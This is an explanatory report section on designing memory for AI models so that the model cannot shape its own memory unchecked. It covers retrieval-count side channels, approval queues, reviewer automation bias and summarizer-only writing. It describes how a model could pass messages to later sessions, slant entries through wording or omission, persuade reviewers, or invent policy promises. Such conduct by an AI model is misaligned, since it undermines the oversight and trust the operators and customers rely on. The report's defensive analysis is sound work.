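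With free search, the assistant writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. This suits questions that take several steps, because the assistant can use what it finds to decide what to search for next. It also gives the model the most control over its context. Earlier, the context was $c_t = \rho(M_0, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the user's request. Under free search it becomes $c_t = \rho(M_0, q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the query the model writes.

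### How much a selection can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit on this influence. If the model could pick any 5 of the 10,000 entries, the number of bits it could convey to its own context would be the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices:

$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{5} = \log_2 \frac{10000 \times 9999 \times 9998 \times 9997 \times 9996}{120} \approx 59.5$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to $\log_2 100000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A 500-token note that the model writes freely could therefore carry about 8,300 bits, or 140 times as much as the selection.

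Both figures are upper bounds, because real prose is much more predictable than random tokens and no search engine lets a model retrieve every possible combination of five entries. The upper bound on selection also rises with the number of searches. Ten searches that together return 50 different entries could carry about 450 bits.

The limit on content matters more than the limit on bits. The model can only select sentences that somebody else put in the store. It can't pass on to its later self the judgment that a customer seemed dishonest, or the claim that 60 days is fine, unless an entry already contains it. But a harmful choice may need very little capacity, since choosing between the return rule and the exception takes one bit.

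The selection also ends when the episode does, and the next session begins with the same store and the same order of results. This is the main advantage of letting a model search a store it cannot write to, and it holds only if nothing records what the model searched for or read.

### Reads that leave a trace

Many memory systems record when they last retrieved each memory. *Generative Agents* (2023), an influential simulation of a small town in which a language model controls the characters, ranks each memory by the sum of its relevance, importance and recency scores. The recency score is about 1 just after the software retrieves a memory and is multiplied by 0.995 every game hour, so after 100 hours without retrieval it falls to $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$.

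The software then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the memory at 0.61 is the stalest, the gap of 0.39 grows to 1, the same as the gap between the most and least relevant memories. So one read can noticeably change what a character remembers next.

*MemoryBank* (2023) applies a similar idea to forgetting. It takes its formula from a psychological theory of human memory, $R = e^{-t/S}$, where $R$ is retention, $t$ is time and $S$ is the strength of the memory. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts the formula and specifies that $S$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each retrieval, which also resets $t$ to 0. With $t$ in days, the retention of a memory that has never been retrieved falls to $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ after five days. A memory that has been retrieved four times still has a retention of $e^{-1}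 \approx 0.37$ five days after the last retrieval. The companion system deletes memories whose retention falls below a threshold, so retrieving a memory in that system helps preserve it.

These designs are still in use. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), almost every memory system since *Generative Agents* refines or replaces one part of that paper's formula. Sun's MemX writes the date and number of retrievals back to its database after every search, and its recency score halves for every 30 days without a retrieval. In Sun's example, two entries match a query equally well, but the one last retrieved yesterday scores 0.66 and the one last retrieved 15 days ago scores 0.58. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), an entry's strength grows with the logarithm of its access count, and the system classes entries with very low retention as forgotten.

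Commercial products do this too. Codex ranks memories by how often the model has cited them. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, though the 28-day period may restart when Copilot validates an entry and uses it. According to the documentation for the code editor VS Code, the agent can also downvote an entry it considers outdated.

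The personal agent OpenClaw goes furthest, because searching its memory can affect which notes are stored permanently. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes an optional background process, off by default, that moves short-term notes into permanent memory. A note qualifies only if it passes thresholds for its overall score, how many times searches have recalled it, and how many distinct queries found it. OpenClaw's command reference lists the defaults for a manual run as a score of 0.75, three recalls and two queries. According to ClawHub's *Signal Dreaming*, a page for a third-party add-on, every memory search updates the counts. An agent could therefore meet the recall and query thresholds by retrieving the same note three times with two differently worded queries.

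Copilot and OpenClaw also let the agent write entries directly, so neither is a read-only memory. But a designer could put the same kind of ranking on top of a store that the assistant can't edit. The content hashes recommended in the previous section would not reveal this, because the entries stay identical while the search software's own records change. If $z_{t-1}$ stands for those records at the end of the previous session, the context becomes $c_t = \rho(M_0, q_t, z_{t-1})$, so what the assistant retrieves in one session can affect what it retrieves in later ones. A tester can detect this by running a fixed list of queries before and after a session and comparing the order of the results.

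Query logs can hold more information than counters because they contain text the model wrote. A 20-token query could carry up to 332 bits, over five times as much as the choice of five entries. This matters only if a later session can see the log, for example as a list of recent searches, or if the search software learns from it.

A cache that saves results for repeated queries can reuse an earlier selection, so it may keep returning the 30-day rule after a new release of the store has cut the period to 14 days. Some caches save the model's internal computations instead. Lin and colleagues cite a study, R²ECAP, in which reusing such a cache could lead to different decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the cached version carried information from the context in which it was built.

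Pruning by use has the most lasting effect, since an entry the model never looks for is eventually deleted. Lin and colleagues warn that this can preserve an attacker's entry and discard legitimate ones. Scoring entries by results doesn't solve the problem. *When to Forget* (2026) rates each entry by how often the agent succeeded in episodes where it retrieved that entry, so an entry never retrieved stays at a neutral 0.5.

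Behnam and Wang show that more elaborate estimates of usefulness also fail to distinguish an entry that search never returns from a worthless one. Simple rules did better in their comparison, picking required entries for deletion at no more than 0.11 times the rate expected by chance. The risk of deleting required entries therefore depends a good deal on the pruning rule.

### Whether models search one-sidedly

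This matters mainly if models search unevenly for evidence on the two sides of a question. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested whether they do, using small fictional worlds in which the researchers knew the right answer and which side each document supported. In the confirmation bias tests, an agent had eight tool calls to answer a question such as who wrote a set of tables. In one version, the user added a wrong guess, said she wasn't sure and asked the agent to check. Each model faced about 200 worlds with and without the guess. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell when the user included the guess.

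| Model | Search returned opposing evidence | Agent opened opposing evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | No detected change | No detected change | No detected change |

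Only the two GPT models went wrong mainly in their queries. Qwen3-Next found most of the opposing evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM and Haiku usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers, so better control over retrieval would do little for them. Three Claude models showed no detectable effect, so one-sided searching is not a fixed property of search agents.

It is also unclear how much the GPT models preferred confirming evidence and how much they merely repeated the user's words. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returned documents containing the wrong name. This matters for designers considering fixed retrieval as a remedy, because the software then always uses the user's message as the query, including any wrong guess. Fixing the query removes the model's contribution to the bias but can leave the user's. If a customer asks about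 the 60-day return period she believes she has, a keyword search will look for 60 days.

The order of results had a broader effect. When a document supporting the wrong answer appeared above one supporting the right answer, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. When Xiao and Yu instead placed all the relevant evidence in the prompt, they detected an order effect in only one model. This favors loading the whole store into the prompt when it is small enough. The two conditions weren't perfectly matched, though, because the searching agents had only three tool calls and saw short snippets until they opened a document. The documents were typically under 20 words long.

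Early results can also change later queries. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a public research agent in 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query over the same documents, but one listed documents supporting a claim first and the other listed opposing documents first. By the fourth round, the two runs were issuing different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had chosen different sequences of documents in 75.0%. In 49% of runs, the average stance of the first two documents the agent read was in a different category (for, against or neutral) from the average of the whole pool.

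Queries from independent runs also diverge without such a push. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared five independent runs on each question of a difficult search benchmark. The overlap between their queries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. Within a run, searches tend to narrow. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) tested seven agents and found that over time they retrieved fewer new documents and kept returning to ones they had already seen.

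*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on why. It tested eleven models on a classic psychology game. Each model saw three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposed more triples, learned whether each one fit, and tried to guess the rule. The models mostly proposed triples that fit their current guess, and those that tested their guesses against counterexamples more often tended to find the rule more often. Prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The evidence is indirect because proposing numbers differs from writing search queries. Proposing triples that fit the current guess can also be sensible when the true rule is narrower than the guess.

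### Countermeasures and their costs

Freezing the ranking data is the easiest fix. The operator switches off retrieval counts and last-read dates, or updates them only when releasing a new version of the store. Apart from caches, the order of results then depends only on the query and the entries. The search software can no longer learn which entries are useful, but it isn't clear how much that learning helps. Sun's benchmarks started with every counter at zero, and the tests of the companion system didn't simulate the passage of time, so neither measured the benefit. Without automatic pruning, people also have to find and delete stale entries.

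Discarding query logs and caches at the end of each session removes the text that the model wrote while searching. The drawback here is larger, because the operator loses the evidence of what the model looked for. Xiao, Wang and colleagues designed a method that uses the few documents an agent read to estimate what the whole pool supports, but it needs a log of how likely the agent was to select each document. With that log, the method cut the average error by 60% in their test on the public agent.

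*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses a simpler measure, which also needs the log. It traces each word of a query to the user, an earlier query or a retrieved document. A word with none of these sources probably came from the model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the log for a limited time where neither the assistant nor the search software can read it. Clearing caches mainly makes searches slower and more expensive.

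The operator can also add entries that the model didn't ask for. Behnam and Wang reserve some places in the context for entries drawn at random with known probabilities. With two random places per query and a pool of 32 entries, every entry appears five or six times in 90 queries. This improved their estimates of which entries mattered. The probability of ranking a required entry above an unneeded one rose from 54%, little better than chance, to 66%.

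But the time this takes grows with the size of the pool. Showing each of the shop's 10,000 entries five times would take 25,000 queries, and the return rule has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being drawn at random in a particular conversation. Random entries therefore help an operator learn about the store but do almost nothing to protect one customer. They also take up space that relevant entries could have used, which Behnam and Wang acknowledge could make some answers worse.

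Adding entries deliberately protects the individual conversation better. The shop could load the current return rule whenever a customer mentions a return, whatever the assistant searches for. Someone has to decide which entries to load this way and keep the list current. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) balances the retrieved documents between the two sides of a question and tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from each. The instruction needs no extra model call, but something has to judge which side each document takes, and many entries in a policy store don't take a side.

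Instructions alone gave mixed results. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next opened opposing evidence more often and its accuracy rose by 23 points. MiniMax also opened it more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

To find out how much the model's choice of queries matters in a particular system, the operator can have the model answer a sample of questions twice from the same store, once with its own queries and once with fixed ones. A statistical correction can't replace this comparison. Xiao, Wang and colleagues proved that a method that recovers the same overall picture however the agent searches can't also measure how much the way it searched changed what it read.

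The comparison requires at least twice as much computation for each sampled question, and each version needs several repetitions because independent runs differ even under the same conditions. In 4,800 runs that varied who chose the documents and who decided when to stop, the effect of letting the agent choose documents was fairly consistent across repetitions (correlation about 0.68), but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was not (about 0.10). A single pair of runs would therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of letting the agent decide when to stop.

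## Having people write or approve the entries

When an assistant can't write to its memory store, a person can decide what goes into it. That person may know things the assistant doesn't, such as that a particular sum of money was a house deposit. How much the model still influences the entries depends on whether the person writes them, approves them or only checks them afterwards.

### Three ways to involve a person

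In the strictest arrangement, people write every entry, as with the shop's refund policies or a CLAUDE.md file that a developer writes from scratch. The model's words enter the store only if a person repeats them, but the store lacks anything nobody had time to write down.

It takes less work to have the model propose entries and a person approve them. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental Gemini CLI feature that does this and is off by default. A background agent reads transcripts of past sessions and drafts changes to memory, which wait in an inbox. The user sees each change as a diff, which shows the lines it would add and remove, and applies or dismisses it. The background agent can't edit active memory files, but the agent the user talks to still can when the user explicitly tells it to remember something. The inbox therefore covers only what the model inferred. Augment Code's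 *Agent Memory Review* (2025) describes a lighter version, in which a button in the chat shows that a new memory is pending and the user approves, edits or discards it there.

The model can also write straight into the store, with a person reviewing the entries later. GitHub lets the owner of a code repository read and delete the facts Copilot has stored about it, but a fact can influence any number of sessions before the owner looks. If the owner checks once a week, a bad entry will have been in use for three and a half days on average before the owner sees it. Copilot's command-line version asks for permission before it stores a memory. Since May 2026, the prompt has also stated whether only the user or every contributor will see the entry (GitHub, 2026).

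### The steps of an approval queue

Ding and colleagues, who found that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving memories, call validation "the missing gate". An approval queue is one way to supply it. Suppose the shop lets its assistant propose policy entries, and after Monday's chat about the coat it proposes "Customers can return coats within 60 days." The queue would handle this in five steps:

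1. The assistant submits the entry, and the software attaches a link to the passage it came from and notes who said it. Here the link leads to the assistant's own mistaken promise.
2. The software finds existing entries on the same subject and displays them beside the proposal, so the reviewer sees the 30-day rule.
3. The reviewer accepts, rewrites or rejects the entry, or narrows it, for example to one customer.
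4. If the reviewer accepts, the software commits exactly the text that was on the screen and records who approved it. Searches can return the entry only from this point.
5. The software gives the entry an expiry date and stops retrieving it on that day unless someone renews it. A seasonal exception might last until January, and a customer's delivery instructions for a year.

The fourth step fails if the agent can read drafts. Gemini CLI keeps pending drafts on disk and doesn't load them automatically. A designer should also block the agent's file tools from accessing the draft inbox, or an unapproved note could still reach the context.

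### Whether people write better entries

The 2026 studies that compare human-written with model-written text are about working instructions for agents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when a task needs them. The benchmark has 87 automatically graded tasks in eight domains. Li, Liu and colleagues ran 18 combinations of a model and agent software three times per task without skills, and three times with skills that people had selected and reviewed. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

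For three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. An agent studied the task and wrote the skills in one session, without solving the task, and then attempted it in a new session with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
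| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with self-written skills than with no skills, but only partly because of what the skills contained. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent never opened them. In one Claude Code case, the agent used up the session writing the skill and didn't deliver a result.

When an agent did open its own note, it could trust it too readily. One note stated as fact that a 3D scan used millimetres. Both runs applied the conversion without question and submitted a mass about a thousand times off the expected answer. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's test was later changed to accept the millimetre reading too, so the case is better evidence that the agent trusted its notes than that the note was clearly wrong.

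The benchmark's design also favors the curated skills, because the team took skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The longest documents added only 0.7 points, while short and medium ones added 19 to 21.5. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reused some of these human-written skills but had to refine them, because some explained things agents could already do and missed the step where agents got stuck.

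Machine-written skills can also outperform human-curated ones. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent draft up to four revisions of a skill, study how each one performed, and submit it to a reviewer that couldn't see the agent's reasoning. On 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, with the newer model GPT-6 Luna, the pass rate was 60.7% with the resulting skills and 56.4% with the human-curated ones. The agent had first refined its own procedure for revising skills. Without that step, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with human-curated skills. Testing and revision may therefore matter more than whether the writer is human.

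The differences are smaller for instruction files in code repositories. Several coding agents use AGENTS.md the way Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 new tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had committed such a file, and on 300 tasks from an older benchmark whose repositories had none. The agents attempted every task both without a file and with one generated by a model. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

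On those new tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared directly, the developers' files did better than the generated ones, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.038). Generated files also raised costs by 20 to 23%, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

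The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv, on average, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. An entry can evidently change an agent's behavior a good deal without improving the result.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks and also found no measurable effect on correctness. A study that small would miss even a 30-point difference about 40% of the time. In the near misses Khatri inspected, the agents lacked engineering skill, not facts about the repository. One very specific entry, a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, did seem to help. With it in context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner.

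These results apply only partly to personal memory. An automatic test can show whether an instruction helped an agent fix a bug, but it can't establish that a user prefers cautious investments. The method behind the best machine-written skills would therefore be of little use here. The user is probably the best check available, which is a good reason to let users approve entries about themselves. The case for having an employee approve notes about customers is weaker, since the employee may know no more about them than the transcript contains. Writing instructions carefully is also different from glancing at a model's draft.

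### How closely people look

Permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks before it runs a command, provide some evidence of how readily people approve what they are asked to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

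A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of proposals if 2% were bad. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic arranged a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions automation bias.

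The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing the prompts with its classifier. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts.

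Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but they are also rarer and closer to what users care about, so users may review them more carefully. This suggests that a memory queue should occasionally ask users to review several proposals together instead of interrupting them for each one.

### What the reviewing costs

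For a larger store, suppose the shop's assistant proposes 600 entries a day, a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, 2% of the proposals are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. Reviewing then takes about 3.3 hours a day. Of the 12 wrong proposals each day, an average of 2.4 get through, or about 72 in a 30-day month. The same arithmetic applies if a separate summarizer proposes the entries.

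The assumed catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong entries, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about 311 would get through each month, compared with 360 without review. This is only an illustration, because a wrong note may be easier or harder to spot than a dangerous command. Twenty seconds is also hardly enough time to check the conversation behind a proposal. At two minutes per proposal, reviewing the queue would take 20 hours a day.

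Expiry dates limit how many wrong entries accumulate. At 2.4 wrong entries a day, the store would hold 876 of them after a year without expiry dates. If every entry expired after 90 days and nobody renewed the wrong ones, it would never hold more than about 216.

The shop can plant errors, as Anthropic did, to measure what share the reviewer catches. One false proposal a day gives 30 a month, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 24 from one who catches four. The software must discard the planted entries even if the reviewer approves them.

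### Holding entries back until someone accepts them

When a reviewer falls behind, the system can either wait or use entries that nobody has approved. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) chose to wait for approval of all outside text. Their system trusts only what the user typed or explicitly confirmed. Web pages, files and tool results enter memory as untrusted, and the main model never sees their text. Instead, it gets handles, which are placeholders it can pass along but not read. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory. Before the main model can read a stored value or use it in a sensitive tool, the software shows the reviewer the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. If the reviewer accepts, the text becomes trusted for that tool.

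Jiang and colleagues proved what this guarantees, and the Lean proof checker verified the core of the proof. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same starting conditions, typed inputs and random choices, but with any differences at all in untrusted memory. Let $\mathrm{DT}$ be the complete record of what the approval screen displayed and what the reviewer decided, and let $\mathrm{Beh}$ be the sequence of the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

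$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

An attacker's text therefore can't affect the agent unless it changes something on the approval screen.

The guarantee in *PerMIT* depends on the reviewer's decisions. "Trusted" means authorized, not necessarily true, so a false statement becomes trusted if a reviewer accepts it. Acceptance also covers an exact value and a tool, regardless of purpose or time. If a user approves an address for one email, the agent can send other emails there later. The theorem limits the influence of outside text, but the model can still choose what to present for review.

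*PerMIT* also lets people share the reviewing. Once enough users have accepted an entry, later users can use it without confirming it again. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, three reviewers all miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If each catches 13.6%, all three miss it 64% of the time, so sharing the reviewing helps little if people don't read the entries. In the shared-memory experiment, up to 90 autonomous agents confirmed entries instead of people. None of the directly injected entries tested gained shared approval, but the experiment did not measure human attention.

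*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restricts an agent's actions more than its memory entries. In one example, a support agent looks up order 841 and makes a tentative record that it qualifies for a refund. Before committing the record, the software checks that the evidence is strong enough and that the record is in date, doesn't contradict another record, and doesn't depend on one awaiting withdrawal. If two records conflict, the one from the source with more authority usually takes precedence, and if the sources have equal authority, the user decides. The agent can't reverse a refund, so the software blocks the payment while the record is tentative, but it allows actions that the agent can reverse.

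This takes much less human work than approving every entry. The shop's reviewer would have to act quickly only on the few proposals that a refund depends on. But more wrong records can get through, because one that passes the checks no longer blocks anything. The evidence check also requires the writer's own confidence to be at least 0.6, unless the source ranks very high. A model that writes the record can therefore influence whether it passes.

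When a committed record later proves wrong, *MemTX* also withdraws the records derived from it, if the software logged the connection. If the agent has already paid a refund based on one of these records, *MemTX* can only flag the payment. In 90 scripted scenarios with five models, *MemTX* was the only one of nine methods that prevented all downstream harm with every model, though its designers wrote the scenarios around the failures it addresses.

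### What the model still influences

When a reviewer can only accept or reject proposed entries, the model still writes every word of them. The reviewer stops entries that look wrong, but the model selects among the many that would look right. Suppose a customer's parcels arrived late twice and she asked for a refund both times. "Has requested two refunds" and "Received two late deliveries" are both true, and a reviewer would probably approve either. If the assistant proposes only the first, it may treat her with suspicion in later sessions.

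Source links help reviewers catch bad wording. GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which the company planted false facts about repositories, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. In every test case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries. A customer's preference is harder to check, because the link shows only that she said something. The link should also show the assistant's preceding message, since Kaneko and colleagues found that an assistant's wording changes what users say.

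The approval screen should leave out the model's argument for its own entry. Anthropic removes Claude's messages before its classifier judges an action, so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic left in the messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Human reviewers may well be just as easy to persuade.

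Reviewers can't use source links to find what the model left out. To find omissions, someone has to read a random sample of whole conversations and write their own entries before looking at the model's proposals. At four minutes each, 15 conversations a day would take an hour. Over a few weeks, comparing the two sets of entries could show, for example, that the assistant is more likely to record a refund request than a late delivery. Reviewers can also draft the most consequential entries themselves from the source, so that they don't start from the model's wording.

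The assistant can still influence people who write entries without seeing any proposal from it. For example, it might tell customers about a 60-day exception that it invented, and a manager might then add the exception to memory because customers complained. The manager could see that the assistant had invented the 60 days only if each complaint were linked to the chat that came before it.

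## Using a separate model as the only writer

Checking every proposed entry would take the shop's staff hours a day. Making a separate summarizer the only writer takes less staff time, because nobody has to approve each entry, and it still keeps the assistant from writing its own memory. The assistant gets read-only access to the store.

### From transcripts to a new store

For the shop, the process has four steps:

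1. During the day, the chat software saves each transcript and marks who wrote each message.
2. At two in the morning, a scheduler starts the summarizer and gives it the new transcripts and the current customer notes.
3. The summarizer drafts entries and merges them with the old ones. It combines duplicates and replaces whatever has gone out of date.
4. The software saves the result as a new store and attaches it, read-only, to sessions that start afterwards.

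ChatGPT moved to this kind of memory in stages. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming: Better memory for a more helpful ChatGPT* (2026), the saved memories introduced in April 2024 relied on ChatGPT taking notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws memories from the chat history without being asked. For a year, dreaming only supplemented the saved memories because it was not good enough to work alone. OpenAI launched a much more capable version on June 4, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*), and now calls dreaming the shared memory foundation for all users.

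In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the new one, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. These tests measure how useful the memory is, but not how much of it originated with the assistant.

Dreaming also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This keeps the memory current, but if a user cancelled a trip without mentioning it, such an update could record a visit that didn't happen.

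Users can see a memory summary, which may omit details, and a list of sources below some responses. The list can show which past chats or files contributed to the response, but OpenAI warns that it may also be incomplete. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the system's wrong inferences are much harder for users to see than wrong facts they stated themselves, which they can quickly spot and delete.

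OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list several smaller memory changes up to the end of October 2026, such as new settings for projects and temporary chats, but no replacement for dreaming. Some users can switch back to the old list of saved memories. One person in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had curated that list by hand as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found it very disruptive when a summarizer took over.

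Anthropic's version gives developers more control. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a run that takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions. The software copies the store, and a Claude model reorganizes the copy, merging duplicates, replacing stale entries and adding new insights. The original store is unchanged, so the developer can review the new one and either attach it to later sessions or discard it. A run takes from minutes to a few hours, and the developer can watch what the model reads and writes. A failed run leaves a half-finished store, so software that attaches new stores automatically should check that the run completed.

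Anthropic announced dreams in May 2026 and still labelled them a research preview in November. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can also let dreaming update memory without review. It reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, a company that uses the service for legal work.

By default, agents can write to memory while they work, and Anthropic presents dreams as a way to clean up what they write. To make the dream the only model that writes, a developer has to attach the store with `read_only` access in every working session.

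*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes LLMA-Mem, a research design that also keeps the raw material. After each task, the system appends a record of the episode to one memory. Every $N$ episodes, it turns these records into reusable procedures, which it stores in a second memory. An agent searches the procedures first and falls back on the episode records only if no procedure is relevant enough. A bad procedure therefore doesn't destroy the records, but it can keep an agent from reading them if it looks relevant.

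### What the assistant loses and keeps

With a summarizer as the only writer, the assistant can't insert a sentence word for word, delete an entry that contradicts it, or choose when a change takes effect. A mistake the assistant makes on Monday afternoon can't reach another customer's session through memory until the summarizer next runs, which leaves several hours to catch it.

However, the assistant can still influence the store, because the summarizer reads its answers in the transcripts. If $G$ is the summarizer, $M_t$ the current store and $T_t$ the new transcripts, the next store is $M_{t+1} = G(M_t, T_t)$. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "I've noted that you qualify for the 60-day return period." The assistant has noted nothing, since it can't write to the store, but the summarizer may well record the sentence as a decision by the shop.

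A model that wanted to leave a message for its later sessions could do so in the same way. It would have to write the message where the customer could see it, so it would be more likely to be caught than if it wrote a private note. This protection is much weaker for an agent that works alone for hours, because its transcript may contain thousands of lines that nobody reads.

Summarizing can also spread an error more widely. Anthropic lists as one advantage of dreaming that it finds lessons in several agents' sessions and shares them. If one agent's wrong guess looks like a lesson, other agents will read it too.

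### Whole conversations or only the user's messages

The shop could give the summarizer only the customers' messages. This is more reliable than telling it to ignore what the assistant said, because the summarizer in Kaneko's simulations didn't always follow that instruction.

ChatGPT has reportedly used this restriction in one part of its memory. In September 2025, Willison quoted the developer Shlok Khemani, who had reverse-engineered the system and found that its history of recent conversations included the user's messages but not the assistant's responses. Willison found this reassuring. When a model gets stuck on a bug, he starts a new chat to get rid of the bad context, and he had worried that memory would bring it back.

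Khemani's finding predates the June 2026 version. It concerned what ChatGPT received at the start of a chat, and the dreaming process may read something different. OpenAI says that dreaming learns from past conversations but doesn't specify whether that includes the assistant's messages.

Leaving out the assistant's messages can remove context that the assistant needs later. Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return a coat, the assistant wrongly says she has 60 days, and she replies, "Great, I'll do it next month." A summarizer that reads the whole conversation might record that she has 60 days, while one that reads only her messages can record only that she plans to return the coat next month. This keeps the false promise out of memory, along with any record that the assistant made it. When she comes back, the assistant will quote the 30-day rule without knowing why she is upset.

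Many replies also make no sense on their own. "Yes, the second one" may be the clearest statement of a preference in the whole chat, but only when read with the two options the assistant offered. And if the customer had written "Great, 60 days is plenty," the error would have entered memory through her own words, even with the assistant's messages removed.

As a compromise, the summarizer could read both sides of the conversation but create entries only from the customer's messages. The assistant's messages would help it interpret the customer's, and software could reject any entry not based on a customer message. The shop should keep the assistant's promises in a separate list for staff that the assistant doesn't read.

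### Unsafe content that survives summarizing

A filter that checks finished summaries may miss their effect on a model that reads them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated online discussions in which several agents took turns replying. The two runs in each pair had the same setup, except that the first agent was told to be hostile in one and constructive in the other. Later agents had neutral instructions, and each saw a running summary of the discussion and the message it was answering.

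An automatic classifier, Detoxify, scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated anything below 0.5 as safe. In 200 pairs of runs with the model GPT-4o mini, every summary passed. They then compared the messages that agents wrote after reading these "safe" summaries:

$$\mathrm{SPG}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t) < \tau, \text{hostile}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t) < \tau, \text{neutral}]$$

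Here $M_t$ is the summary, $v_{t+1}$ is the next message and $\tau$ is the threshold of 0.5. The average toxicity was 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one, a gap of 0.140. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. A summary might say only that a discussion "has become heated", which no filter would block, but the next agent replies with hostility.

The summaries weren't responsible for the whole gap, since the agents also saw the message they were answering. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. The summary alone had an effect of just 0.012 on another measure, the average rise in toxicity across all the messages that other agents wrote. The gap was also far smaller with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.015. Both models are now old and small, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a current product.

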